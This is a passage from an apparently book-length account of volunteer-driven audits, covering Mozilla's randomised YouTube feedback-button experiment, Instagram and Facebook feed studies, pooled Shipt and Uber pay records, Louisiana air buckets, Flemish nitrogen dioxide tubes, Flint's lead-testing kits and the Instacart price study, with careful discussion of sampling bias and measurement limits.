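Mozilla's second study used random assignment, which its first had not. YouTube tells people who dislike their recommendations to use its controls, and many volunteers had complained that the controls did nothing. From December 2021 to June 2022, a new version of the extension placed a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension assigned each consenting volunteer to one of six groups with equal probability. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the person's watch history. In a control group the button sent nothing, and the last group saw no button. Mozilla told volunteers beforehand, in its *Privacy Notice*, that their button might send no feedback.

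Mozilla compares the silent button to the placebo in a medical trial. People who reject a video may lose interest in its subject anyway, and what is popular on YouTube changes from week to week, so unwanted videos would become rarer even if YouTube's controls did nothing. The control group, which had the silent button, measures that decline. Because each person's signal was chosen at random, the groups should have had similar tastes at the start.

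After removing bots and other oddities, Mozilla had 22,722 participants, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. The extension paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended later. Mozilla counted a later video as a bad recommendation if it was too similar to the rejected one. Research assistants rated 44,434 of the about 163 million pairs by hand, and Mozilla trained software on those ratings to estimate the rest.

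| What the button sent | Bad recommendations among hand-rated pairs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 39% | |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The rates in the middle column come from Tubefilter (2022), which wrongly describes them as percentages of participants. They are percentages of the video pairs that Mozilla's assistants rated. Mozilla selected pairs ranging from those the software scored as harmless to those it scored as almost certainly bad, so bad pairs were heavily over-represented. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates the control group's rate across all pairs at about 2.3%. A person who never sent YouTube any feedback would therefore find a close match to a given rejected video in about one recommendation in 43, far less often than 39% suggests.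 The last column, from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, is more reliable than the percentages it is calculated from, because it compares groups whose pairs the assistants rated in the same way.

YouTube did not dispute the numbers. The Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* quotes YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez as saying that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. She also said Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work. Mozilla concedes part of this, writing that one click perhaps should not suppress a whole subject forever. How bad 43% looks therefore depends on what one thinks YouTube promises the button will do.

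Mozilla also tested "Don't recommend channel" by a stricter standard, because that button is meant to stop all recommendations from the rejected video's channel. That channel accounted for 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% among people whose button sent the channel signal, a reduction of about three quarters. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because people later searched for the channel and watched it again, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

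Randomisation made the groups comparable with one another but not representative of YouTube's two billion or so other users, and the 6,147 people who rejected something were presumably more annoyed than most. Self-selection is still less of a problem here than in the first study, because annoyed users are the ones who need the button to work.

### Posted and seen on Instagram

AlgorithmWatch's investigation started from a complaint by people who make their living on Instagram. One food entrepreneur felt that her pictures reached few of her followers unless she wore a swimsuit in them. She could see how many people liked each picture but not how many followers Instagram had shown it to, so she could not tell whether a picture got few likes because her followers didn't care for it or because few of them had seen it.

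AlgorithmWatch's solution was to compare two lists. One held everything that a set of accounts posted, and the other held whatever turned up in the feeds of volunteers who followed them. Schacht (2020), in *Undress or fail*, defines the measure as

over-representation = share of a type of post among posts seen ÷ share of that type among posts published

Kayser-Bril's *Undress or fail* compared what 37 professional accounts posted with what volunteers saw from them. Posts showing women in underwear or bikinis, or bare-chested men, made up 21% of the total but 30% of what the volunteers saw. The ratio of the second share to the first is about 1.4, where 1 would mean that such posts appeared as often as their share of the total predicted. Pictures of food and landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear than their share predicted.

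The finding rested on only 26 volunteers. Schacht reports that a few of them supplied a large share of the data and that about a third did not fit the overall pattern. The result passed a standard test of statistical significance, but that test treats each sighting of a post as independent. The fewer than 3,000 sightings came from 26 people and were often repeat sightings of the same post, so the real uncertainty was larger than the test implies. The data also could not show whether Instagram favoured bare skin or favoured popular posts, which happened to show it. Facebook, which owned Instagram, said it ranks posts by the interests a user has shown, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear."

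AlgorithmWatch tried to address these objections with a larger study before the Dutch election of March 2021. It and three Dutch news organisations recruited 675 volunteers, each of whom followed three politicians or parties. AlgorithmWatch's *Politicians can do well on Instagram. Political posts, less so* reports that a picture with a face had a 32% chance of reaching a volunteer's feed, while a picture of text had a 30% chance. This small gap persisted after the analysts allowed for a post's age, its likes and comments, and how many accounts the volunteer followed. If the gap is real, politicians gain a slight advantage by posting pictures of themselves rather than text about their policies.

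Facebook again answered that feeds reflect what each user chooses to interact with. AlgorithmWatch reasonably replied that many of its volunteers were new to Instagram, which had little information about their tastes, and that the pattern barely changed when hundreds of new volunteers joined in November 2020. If the feeds had followed only personal taste, the new volunteers should have changed the pattern. The labelling was a weaker part of the study. Software labelled most of the pictures, and those labels showed Instagram moving food pictures down, whereas the 32 food pictures that people labelled by hand tended to move up. The analysts could find no explanation except chance.

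AlgorithmWatch reported that about 1,500 people had installed the extension over 14 months when it closed the project in July 2021 under pressure from Facebook. By then, volunteers in Germany had been sending in their feeds for three months, ahead of that year's federal election. The newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* analysed these feeds and found that posts by politicians from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) appeared much higher than those by politicians from other parties. AlgorithmWatch's *Instagram algorithm* warns against reading this as favouritism, since AfD politicians may have posted more faces and less text.

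Researchers still use the same comparison. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compares what 436 German politicians posted on X, formerly Twitter, with what appeared in its "For You" feed. AfD politicians wrote 15.2% of the posts but filled 37.9% of the feed places that went to politicians. For the left-wing populist party BSW, the figures were 1.4% and 10.6%. Schacht's measure gives about 2.5 for the AfD and 7.6 for BSW, both well above anything AlgorithmWatch found. The imbalance is large, but it could arise either because X favours these parties or because it rewards the kind of argument their posts provoke.

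### Paying a panel instead

These volunteers had all heard of a campaign and decided to help. The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, tried to avoid that self-selection bias in its Citizen Browser project by having a survey company invite a nationally representative sample of American adults to share their Facebook feeds for pay. Between December 2020 and early March 2021, 2,601 people contributed, according to the project description reproduced in The Living Library's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer*.

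Although the invitation was representative, the resulting panel was not. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) explains that members needed a desktop or laptop computer, the Chrome browser and an active Facebook account. The software could not record what people read on their phones. Trump voters were also hard to recruit. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) compared the feeds of 674 Trump voters and 1,659 Biden voters, although the two candidates had finished within five points of each other.

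For many questions this imbalance mattered little, because The Markup compared the groups instead of pooling them. In January 2021, it reported that very few news stories about that month's attack on the US Capitol had reached both Trump and Biden voters on the panel. The comparison does not explain why, since a feed depends on a person's friends and the pages they follow. The Markup itself cautions that its data do not prove Facebook chose to send different news to different groups.

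The panel provided stronger evidence when it was used to check a promise. After the Capitol attack, Facebook said it would stop recommending political groups to its users. Six months later, the Markup's panel was still receiving such recommendations, as AlgorithmWatch recalls in its account of closing the Instagram project. Like the finding about Instacart prices, this one does not depend on a representative sample.

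Northeastern University's National Internet Observatory has since turned the idea into a permanent service. Participants install a browser extension, a mobile app or both, and answer surveys about themselves. Approved researchers from other universities can analyse the records. The phone data fill the largest gap in Citizen Browser. The observatory supplies data for many studies, so it has no single sample or main result to compare with Mozilla's.

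For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. They had agreed to share their browsing and belonged to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses at random. They made 68,879 Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI-written summary above the results. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to a page with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to a page with one.

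The harm falls on websites, which each lose a few readers at a time and cannot see the searches that sent them no one. Pew's figures suggest about seven fewer clicks per hundred searches when Google shows a summary. But Google does not add summaries at random. They appeared far more often for long queries and questions than for queries of one or two words. A person who asks a simple question may not need a website once she has the answer, while someone who types the name of a shop nearly always wants to click. Some of the difference between 8% and 15% would therefore exist without the summaries, and browsing records alone cannot show how much. Google objected that Pew's method was flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative of Google's search traffic. Pew recruited participants better than any of the volunteer projects did, but its study lacked the random assignment that made Mozilla's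 button experiment convincing.

### Pooling pay statements

Gig workers, whom companies pay by the job through an app, have a more direct reason to combine their records. Each worker knows her own pay but not the formula behind it, so she can't tell from her records alone whether a bad week was bad luck.

Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its shoppers $5 plus 7.5% of the order, so a $100 order earned $12.50. In 2020 it switched them to an unpublished formula that took estimated effort into account. Willy Solis, a Shipt shopper, suspected a pay cut and began collecting screenshots from colleagues. *Shipt's Algorithm Squeezed Gig Workers. They Fought Back* (Calacci, 2024) describes the tool that Calacci then built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Solis and the labour group Coworker.org. Shoppers texted in screenshots of their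 pay. The software read the figures, calculated what the shopper would have earned for the same order under the old formula, and showed the shopper the difference.

Shipt's old pay formula was published, so the pay for each order could be compared with what that formula would have paid. This made even a modest sample useful. More than 200 workers sent over 5,600 screenshots. About 40% of the workers were earning less than before, while others were earning more. An average across all of them would have hidden the losses, and a worker who had gained would have had no reason to believe the complaints. Workers chose whether to take part, and those with a grievance had more reason to send screenshots, so the 40% may not hold for Shipt's whole workforce.

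In Britain, Uber drivers used records requests on a much larger scale. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, who had obtained their files from Uber under data-protection law with help from the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange. The study compared the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, which are no longer tied to fixed rates for time and distance.

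After the change, 82% of the drivers earned less per hour. Average hourly income, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel, fell from more than £22 to just over £19. The files included both passenger fares and driver pay, so the researchers could also calculate Uber's share of each fare. The median share rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

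Comparing drivers with their own past removes much of the bias that comes from who volunteers, because a driver who is always unlucky or works in a poor area has the same disadvantage in both periods. But the comparison does not account for other changes in 2023. If more people had started driving for Uber, each would have waited longer between trips and earned less per hour under any pricing system. The rise in Uber's share is harder to explain that way, because waiting time does not affect how the company divides a fare.

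### Privacy, drop-out and missing phones

When a volunteer shares her Facebook feed, she also shares the names and posts of friends who haven't agreed to it. The Markup's *Launching Citizen Browser* describes software that finds and discards such details automatically, part of a system that took ten months to build. AlgorithmWatch deleted posts by people outside the study as soon as they reached its server.

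AlgorithmWatch also ran account names through a hash function, which turns each name into a string of characters that nobody can turn back into the name. Its instructions told volunteers that they could see their data by sending in their username, which staff would use to find the matching records. Anyone able to repeat that calculation could do the same with a list of names, so hashing protects people less against a determined reader than against a casual one.

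Strict privacy limits what a study can conclude. AlgorithmWatch collected no information about its Dutch volunteers, not even where they lived or how they voted, so it could not tell how they differed from other Instagram users or correct for the differences. The Markup asked its panelists for their age, race, education and politics, which made its comparisons possible but meant that a leak of its database would do more harm.

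Volunteers also drop out of these studies. The Dutch study had 567 active volunteers in November 2020 and 33 by February 2021, a loss of 94% just before the election it was meant to cover. AlgorithmWatch suspected that some had tired of following politicians they disliked. If so, the people who stayed were more tolerant of politicians than those who left, and their feeds may have differed as a result. Dropout is less of a problem with pay statements, because a driver can hand over several years of records at once.

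Nearly all the browser projects were limited because they could not record what people did on their phones. If an Instagram user muted a politician on her phone, for example, AlgorithmWatch's extension on her computer would record only that his posts had disappeared. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether she had muted him or Instagram had stopped showing her his posts.

A researcher who opens a new account for a test avoids most of these difficulties and can keep everything the same except the one thing under study. But a new account has no friends or history, so it cannot show what YouTube recommends to someone after years of viewing, or what Uber takes from a driver's fares over a working year. Donated records can, and they count each experience as often as it happened, whereas a tester has to guess which questions or searches are typical. For the same reason, some researchers now ask people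 for their conversations with chatbots, where the harm may build up over months. Mozilla's silent button combined both advantages by running a controlled test inside accounts people already used. This worked only because volunteers could press YouTube's controls themselves, and a browser extension could not test Uber's pay in the same way because it cannot randomly assign drivers to last year's pay formula.

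## Volunteers with air samplers and water kits

People who donate their feeds or pay statements hand over records that software has already made. Nobody keeps records of the air outside a particular house or the lead in its tap water, so residents who want them have to take the measurements themselves. In three campaigns, beside chemical plants in Louisiana, across the Belgian region of Flanders and in Flint, Michigan, volunteers collected samples with simple equipment and laboratories analysed them. Officials responded very differently to the three sets of results. Their responses depended more on whether the volunteers had measured the quantity that the law limits than on the quality of the laboratory work, which mattered little.

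### A bucket and a vacuum cleaner

In 1995 an engineering firm built an air sampler for people in northern California who lived near an oil refinery that had had a series of toxic leaks. It came without building plans. Ottinger and Dosemagen (2020), in *Ensuring the Bucket's Continued Place in the Frontline Community Toolbox*, recount that staff and interns at the nonprofit Communities for a Better Environment worked out how to copy it and wrote instructions. Groups near refineries and chemical plants elsewhere, often called bucket brigades, then built their own.

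*Buckets of Resistance* (Ottinger, 2010) describes an air sampler made from a sealed five-gallon plastic bucket with an empty plastic bag inside. A hand-held vacuum cleaner pumps air out of the bucket, which draws outside air through a steel inlet into the bag and fills it within three to six minutes. The resident sends the bag to a commercial laboratory, which measures the concentration of each chemical using the federal method TO-15. The Louisiana Bucket Brigade told residents to take a sample only when they rated the smell at least seven out of ten.

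Louisiana's regulators also used TO-15, but they collected air by pumping it into a steel canister at a constant rate for 24 hours, every sixth day. Ottinger interviewed regulators and industry scientists in 2002 and 2003 and found that nearly all their doubts about the buckets concerned the sampling, and that nobody questioned the laboratory's figures. Jim Hazlett, who ran toxic-air monitoring for the state, said that the plastic bags were often "dirty", with residues that then appeared in the results. Others suggested that residents stored the bags badly or took samples near idling cars and cigarettes.

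The shared method also allowed government laboratories to test the bucket. A regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved a quality plan for bucket sampling in one Californian county, judging the data good enough to inform residents and local officials. Activists elsewhere exaggerated this by claiming that the bucket was "EPA-approved". In 2002 and 2003, Houston-area residents filled buckets and canisters at the same time in an EPA-sponsored trial. The bucket and canister results agreed in only some cases, and Hazlett thought this confirmed his doubts.

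### Peaks and averages

Even a perfect bucket sample could not have shown whether the air violated Louisiana's standards, which limit the average concentration of each of about 100 toxic air pollutants over either eight hours or a year. Chemicals that cause cancer, such as benzene, generally have annual limits, because toxicologists tend to treat cancer as an effect of long exposure. In 2000, residents of the town of New Sarpy and the Louisiana Bucket Brigade announced that they had found benzene at three and a half times the state standard, based on a measurement lasting a few minutes. If the air had been free of benzene the rest of the time, that concentration would have had to last about 104 days of the year to break an annual limit.

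Hazlett was right, under the law as written, when he objected that nobody could "take that data and apply it to an ambient air standard" and that newspaper headlines making the comparison were untrue.

According to Ottinger, the activists knew that the two numbers covered different periods but compared them anyway, because they thought the law measured the wrong thing. Their neighbours described fires, flares and leaks that left them short of breath or with stinging eyes. Denny Larson, the organiser who did most to spread the bucket, blamed illness in these towns on people being repeatedly "gassed". Such events barely show up in an average. If a pollutant stays at 1 unit all day except for six minutes at 100 units, a 24-hour canister will read about 1.4, and there is a five in six chance that nobody is sampling that day.

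The residents claimed that short bursts of some chemicals cause immediate symptoms, and that repeated bursts also cause more long-term disease than the yearly average would predict. The first claim is easier to accept. Such bursts do cause immediate symptoms, which is why North Carolina sets one-hour limits for irritants. Air samplers can't settle the second claim, which is a question for health research. Ottinger suggests that regulators who took the buckets seriously might have prompted such research. Its absence resembles the undone science that Frickel and colleagues describe.

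Ottinger concludes that standards both helped and hurt the residents. Regulators trusted the residents' numbers enough to look into high readings because the residents used the standard laboratory method. But the legal standard was an average over a long period, so regulators could accept a reading as accurate and still rule it irrelevant to whether the air was safe. Ottinger spoke to only about five regulators and had volunteered for the Louisiana Bucket Brigade, but Hazlett's words support this interpretation, and in 2024 Louisiana passed a law restricting community air data.

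The residents also could not easily switch to the official method. Taking a canister sample every sixth day means about 61 laboratory analyses a year at each site, more than even a well-funded nonprofit could afford. Adopting the method would also have meant accepting that only averages matter. Ottinger suggests using a monitor that measures continuously, because its readings give both the average and the peaks. Cheaper continuous monitors have since become available, but Ottinger and Dosemagen, who help communities use buckets, say that buckets still detect more chemicals at lower concentrations.

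A bucket sample taken at the worst moment can prove that something happened, but not how often it happens. The same is true of a screenshot of a chatbot's worst answer.

### What happened in Diamond

Diamond was a Black neighbourhood in Norco, Louisiana, where some homes stood fifty feet from a Shell Chemical plant. From the late 1990s its residents campaigned for Shell to buy their houses so they could move away. In 1998 one of their bucket samples showed high levels of methyl ethyl ketone, an industrial solvent. Environmental agencies confirmed the result with their own monitoring and traced it to a leak at the plant. Activists told Ottinger that regulators almost never acted when residents complained of a smell but had no measurement.

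The campaign ended in 2002, when Shell agreed to buy the homes of residents who wanted to leave. It is hard to tell how much the buckets contributed, because the residents had also organised and protested for years. Ottinger credits the buckets with helping to prompt a long study of Norco's air, and says they may have contributed to regulators' decision to take enforcement action against Shell.

That study contradicted the residents' view of the air. Shell and the neighbouring Motiva refinery paid for it, regulators supervised it, and it followed the state's method exactly, collecting 24-hour canister samples every sixth day. The companies announced that Norco's air met state standards and implied that it posed no risk to health, and regulators readily accepted this. The residents of Diamond had won the chance to move, but the state still judged the air there in the same way.

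Bucket users had more success where they needed only to show that a particular plant was leaking. Ottinger and Dosemagen report that residents of Tonawanda, New York, used bucket samples to hold the Tonawanda Coke plant accountable for benzene emissions, and that bucket sampling in South Africa contributed to a national air-quality law.

### Two tubes on each window

The organisers of CurieuzeNeuzen (Antwerp dialect for "nosy people"), a Flemish project, planned from the start to compare their nitrogen dioxide measurements with the European Union's legal limit, which was an annual average of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. The gas comes largely from traffic, and its levels can change sharply from one street to the next, so readings from a few official stations cannot represent a whole city.

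The University of Antwerp, the newspaper De Standaard and the Flanders Environment Agency (VMM) ran CurieuzeNeuzen Vlaanderen in 2018. HIVA-KU Leuven's *Maatschappelijke impact van het citizen science project CurieuzeNeuzen Vlaanderen* gives the number of applicants as 52,630. The organisers chose 20,000 of them, including some schools and companies. Each participant fixed a V-shaped board, like an estate agent's sign, to a window facing the street, preferably one floor up. Two small plastic tubes hung inside the board from 28 April to 26 May. More than 99% of participants returned their tubes, according to Panorama's *Citizens are encouraged to be nosy about air quality*.

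A tube of this kind, known as a Palmes tube, has no pump or battery. Nitrogen dioxide drifts in at the open end and sticks to a chemical at the closed end, and the laboratory calculates the average concentration from the total amount collected. According to CEN's *EN 16339:2013* (2013), the European standard for the method, the tube typically collects the gas from about one cubic centimetre of air a minute. Over four weeks, that is roughly 40 litres of air, which on an average Flemish street contains a little under a millionth of a gram of nitrogen dioxide. The tube saturates after about a month, so it can't be left up for a year.

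The second tube at each house was a check on the first, and the two typically differed by 1.7 micrograms (Hooyberghs, De Craemer and colleagues, 2022, *Validation and optimization of the ATMO-Street air quality model chain*). Both tubes could still be wrong in the same way, so the organisers also hung tubes beside 24 official monitoring stations and used the stations' readings to correct all the others. This calibration matters a great deal for cheap samplers. In a 2016 forerunner of the project in Antwerp, the tubes beside the official stations read much too low. Calibration can correct an error that is the same everywhere, but no single correction can fix the readings from the Houston buckets, which agreed with the canisters on some occasions and disagreed on others.

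Hooyberghs and colleagues estimate the error remaining after calibration at 2.2 micrograms and add the two errors to get 3.9, about 10% at the legal limit. This is cautious, since independent errors partly cancel and the usual formula would give about 2.8. Tube readings could therefore reliably distinguish a clean street from a dirty one, but could not show whether a house with a reading of 38 or 42 was above or below the limit.

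### From four weeks to a year

The tubes measured average concentrations over four weeks in spring, but the limit applied to the annual average. The official stations run all year, so their data show how the two averages are related. If the stations averaged 20 micrograms during those four weeks and 24 over the year, for example, the simplest correction would multiply every tube's result by 1.2. In *Using Large-Scale NO2 Data from Citizen Science for Air-Quality Compliance*, De Craemer, Vercauteren and colleagues (2020) instead fitted a statistical model to the station data and applied it to the tube results. They found that the added uncertainty stayed within the EU's quality objectives for air monitoring.

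The method assumes that pollution on a street with a tube varies through the year much as it does on the streets with stations. The organisers had chosen May partly because pollution is usually close to the annual average then and no long holiday empties the roads. But May 2018 was unusually warm, dry and still, and the wind came mostly from the north instead of the southwest. Station data can be used to correct for weather that affected all of Flanders alike, but it is less useful for a house just north of a motorway, which would have received less of the motorway's fumes than in a normal month.

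VMM's *Resultaten CurieuzeNeuzen Vlaanderen 2018* (2018) gives results for 19,155 sites. The average was 22.8 micrograms. The lowest reading, 10.9, came from a country road and the highest, 75.3, from a junction in the small municipality of Houthalen-Helchteren. About 2.3% of sites, or some 440, were over the limit of 40. That share is probably a little too high, because many more sites lie just below the limit than just above it, so random error pushes more sites over it than under it. The figure also can't be read as the share of Flemish homes over the limit, since people on busy streets may have been keener to apply.

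Whether 2.3% is reassuring depends on the limit. The World Health Organization's guideline was also 40 in 2018, but the organization has since cut it to 10, and even the cleanest site exceeded that level.

Inside Antwerp's ring road, 31.5% of sites exceeded 40, while the Flemish government reported that none of its automatic stations in the Antwerp area did so in 2018. Both can be true, because a handful of stations will miss many of the narrow, busy streets where buildings trap exhaust. Some villages also had high readings, typically at a central junction where cars queue between rows of houses. VMM warned participants that a reading at the front window did not measure their own exposure, since people spend on average only about a third of their time at home.

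### Working with the agency and a newspaper

The 2016 project had a different sponsor. It grew out of Ringland, a citizens' movement that wanted to put Antwerp's ring road underground and so had a stake in showing that traffic pollution was bad. *Citizen science on speed* (Van Brussel and Huyse, 2018), co-written by someone who worked on the project, reports that the organisers needed VMM's permission to hang tubes at its eight stations in the city. If VMM had refused, they could not have corrected their 2,000 readings.

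By 2018 the agency, VMM, was a full partner in what De Craemer, Vercauteren and colleagues (2019) call "an unusual consortium". The project gained access to stations across Flanders and to the official data for converting a month's measurements into an annual estimate. The newspaper helped to attract tens of thousands of applicants and published a map with a coloured dot for every site. VMM described the data as reliable in its announcement, so it could hardly dismiss them later as amateur work, as regulators had in Louisiana.

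This arrangement made the project less independent. The agency belongs to the government responsible for the region's air, and its stations served as the reference, so any error they shared would have affected all 20,000 results. A newspaper that has put its name to a project is also badly placed to investigate it. These risks exist even if nobody abuses the arrangement. A study by the university VUB of fifty years of air-pollution activism in Brussels found that scientific expertise was used to defend the status quo as often as to support citizens' demands.

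In this case the partnership did not prevent findings that were awkward for the agency. VMM uses a computer model, ATMO-Street, to estimate pollution on streets without a monitoring station and to judge the effect of planned policies. Hooyberghs and colleagues, several of whom worked for VMM or for the institute that ran the model, compared its estimates with 17,886 of the volunteers' readings. The estimates were about 20% too low on average.

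They traced much of the gap to the countryside. Rural Flanders has few official stations, so the model had relied heavily on stations in rural Wallonia, in southern Belgium, where the air is cleaner. A mapping fault also made it ignore the effect of buildings at some addresses, especially on streets running diagonally across the map. Earlier checks, which used a few dozen sites at most, had missed both problems. After corrections, the average error fell from 4.1 micrograms to 2.7. Some improvement was bound to appear because the team used the volunteers' data both to find the faults and to test the repair. The correlation between the model and the measurements did not change. Still, the volunteers had exposed errors in a model the government uses to make decisions, and the people who maintained it published them.

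### Three bottles from each kitchen

In Flint the volunteers had no official partner, and the government insisted that there was no problem. In April 2014 the city stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit and began drawing from the Flint River. The river water was more corrosive, and the city did not add chemicals to protect the pipes, so lead from old pipes and solder got into the water. Tests in April 2015 at the home of one resident, LeeAnne Walters, found between 217 and 13,200 micrograms of lead per litre, compared with a federal action level of 15.

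One house could have been an exception, so in August 2015 Walters and other residents joined a team from Virginia Tech to test the whole city. Pieper, Martin and colleagues describe the three-bottle kit in *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*. Residents left the water standing in their pipes for at least six hours, usually overnight, and then filled a one-litre bottle with the first water from the tap. They ran the tap for 45 seconds and filled a second bottle, then for two more minutes and filled a third. Each householder sealed and signed the kit to guard against tampering. After every 10 to 15 bottles, the laboratory also tested pure water and samples with a known amount of lead to check its instruments.

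The first bottle followed the official test. Under the federal Lead and Copper Rule, a city has to act if more than 10% of first-draw samples from high-risk homes exceed 15 micrograms. In other words, it has to act if the 90th percentile, the value that nine-tenths of samples do not exceed, is above 15. The residents returned 277 of 300 kits, and 268 were valid. The 90th percentile was 26.8 micrograms, and 17% of homes were over 15. The team had earlier published a provisional 90th percentile of 25.2, from 252 homes, in *Lead testing results for water sampled by residents*.

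Running the tap lowered lead levels in most homes, and the 90th percentile fell to 11.3 in the second bottle and 6.6 in the third. But in 13% of homes the second bottle held more lead than the first, and one reached 1,051 micrograms, probably because flakes of rust containing lead had broken loose.

### The choice of homes

The city's own results under the same rule were 6 micrograms in 2014 and 11 in 2015, both within the limit. Michigan's environment department and the EPA openly criticised the Virginia Tech results. The department's spokesman, Brad Wurfel, told reporters that the team specialised in looking for lead and found it wherever it went. This does not explain why residents' bottles from all over Flint contained so much lead, though it might be a fair worry about which city such a team chooses to visit.

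The volunteers had chosen themselves, which was a better objection, but this probably made their results understate the lead. The rule requires a city with enough lead service lines (the pipes that join a house to the main) to take at least half its samples from homes that have one. Pieper and colleagues later matched the addresses to city records and found lead lines at only 12% of the volunteers' homes. A sample that followed the rule would have included more of these homes and so, most likely, more lead.

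The same records showed that few homes in the city's official tests had lead lines, only nine of roughly 100 in 2014 and seven of 69 in 2015. A separate analysis, *Monitoring the aftermath of Flint drinking water contamination crisis* (2017), also attributes part of the delay in reporting high lead levels to the choice of sites away from lead pipes. To see how much the choice mattered, Pieper and colleagues selected groups of homes with different pipes from the volunteers' data and recalculated the result.

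| Homes in the sample | 90th percentile, micrograms per litre |
|---|---|
| City's official sample, 2015 | 11 |
| Volunteers' homes with copper lines only | 10.7 |
| Volunteers' homes without lead lines | 18.2 |
| All volunteers' homes | 26.8 |
| Half with lead lines, as the rule requires | 31.7 |
| All with lead lines | 68.4 |

The same water on the same days could pass or fail the test depending on which homes the testers chose. The official figure for 2015 is close to the volunteers' figure for just the homes with copper lines.

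### Blood tests and a late start

Tap water tests measure the lead that people might swallow. Evidence that it had reached them came from Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician in Flint, who compared routine blood tests on young children from before and after the change of water. The share with elevated lead had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%, and the rise was largest in the neighbourhoods with the most lead in their water. State officials at first disputed this too, then found the same pattern in their own records. Flint went back to Detroit's water on 16 October 2015, about two months after the volunteers had collected their samples.

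The two sets of data supported each other because they had different weaknesses. Self-selection among the volunteers could have biased the water samples but not the hospital's records, while old paint and other sources of lead could have raised children's blood lead but not the lead in the water samples. The data can't show what would have happened if only one set had existed, and an EPA employee had already warned of the danger in a memo. Blood lead, like strontium-90 in baby teeth, measures exposure rather than illness.

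The volunteers also started late. Siddhartha Roy and Marc Edwards of the Virginia Tech team later estimated past lead levels from the city's sewage sludge, which collects lead released from plumbing across the city. They reported in Undark (2020) that more than three quarters of the extra lead exposure had occurred between June and August 2014, a year before the first kit. The residents' water samples could not show that exposure because a water sample, unlike a tooth, holds no record of past years.

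### Matching the legal test

| | Buckets in Louisiana | Tubes in Flanders | Kits in Flint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What volunteers measured | A few minutes of bad air | Four weeks of ordinary air | First water after six hours |
| What the law limited | Average over eight hours or a year | Average over a year | Share of high-risk homes above 15 micrograms |
| How they bridged the gap | They did not | Year-round data from official stations | Little gap, apart from the choice of homes |
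| Official partner | None in Norco | State environment agency | None in the first round |

Flint's residents could do without official help because the official test was cheap, requiring one bottle from each home and a laboratory, and the rule was public. The Flemish volunteers needed the agency's data to compare their results with an annual limit. In Louisiana, the law required evidence that residents could not afford and that would have left out what they most wanted to show. How much official help a community needs therefore depends a good deal on how the government has written its limits.

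Most harms from AI have no such limit. A researcher who tests chatbots on questions about voting has no legal limit on errors to compare the results with, and no official measurements to calibrate the test against. The company can object to any choice of questions, as Michigan's officials objected to the choice of homes, but it cannot point to a standard set that the researcher should have used.

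Publishing the data helps answer such objections. The Flint team released every result in *Lead Results from Tap Water Sampling in Flint, MI* (2015), with a comparison for selected homes that the state had also tested. It then returned to the same homes and used the same three-bottle method. Edwards had paid for the first round from research funds he controlled, but the EPA, which had criticised that round, paid for the next three. Among the 156 homes in all four rounds, the 90th percentile fell from 28.0 micrograms in August 2015 to 8.4 in November 2016. By August 2017 it was 7.9 in the homes the team was still testing, close to the state's own figures of 6 and 7. This time the attacks came from activists, who objected to data showing that the water had improved.

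## Coordinated tests and random samples of live AI systems

Everyone who collected water samples in Flint followed the same instructions, so the differences between homes came mostly from the plumbing. Researchers can control conditions in much the same way when they audit software. They plan their inputs to a working system and record its outputs, usually without access to its code. If many people make the same request at the same time, they can show whether a company treats customers differently. A fixed list of questions shows how often a chatbot fails on those questions, but researchers need a random sample of a system's output to estimate how much harmful material it has produced in total.

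### Filling the same cart

Grocery prices vary by day and by store, so two receipts with different totals prove little. In the Instacart study, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union ruled out those explanations by having volunteers shop from the same store at the same time. According to Groundwork Collaborative, they held five sessions, each covering one Safeway or Target store in Seattle, Washington, Saint Paul or North Canton, Ohio. In four of the sessions, volunteers joined a video call and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They chose store pick-up or entered the store's own address so that delivery to their homes could not affect the price. They then took screenshots and left without buying anything.

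For the fifth session, volunteers sat in a conference room about a mile from the store. Their results looked the same as the online ones, so the shoppers' locations probably did not explain the differences.

News reports disagree about the size of the study because the researchers could use only 193 of the 437 submissions. *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) gives about 200 volunteers, while PYMNTS's *Instacart Halts Algorithmic Price Testing Following Consumer Reports Study* gives 437. Many of the other volunteers had left items out of their screenshots or picked the wrong size of a product. Excluding their submissions should not have created false price differences, because each remaining screenshot shows the store, the item and the price.

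Instacart offered 74% of the items at more than one price, or about 71 of the roughly 96 combinations of item and store covered in the five sessions. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. These percentages describe a short shopping list at five stores, so the share for everything Instacart sells could be quite different. The practice extended beyond this sample. In November, 88 volunteers priced two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

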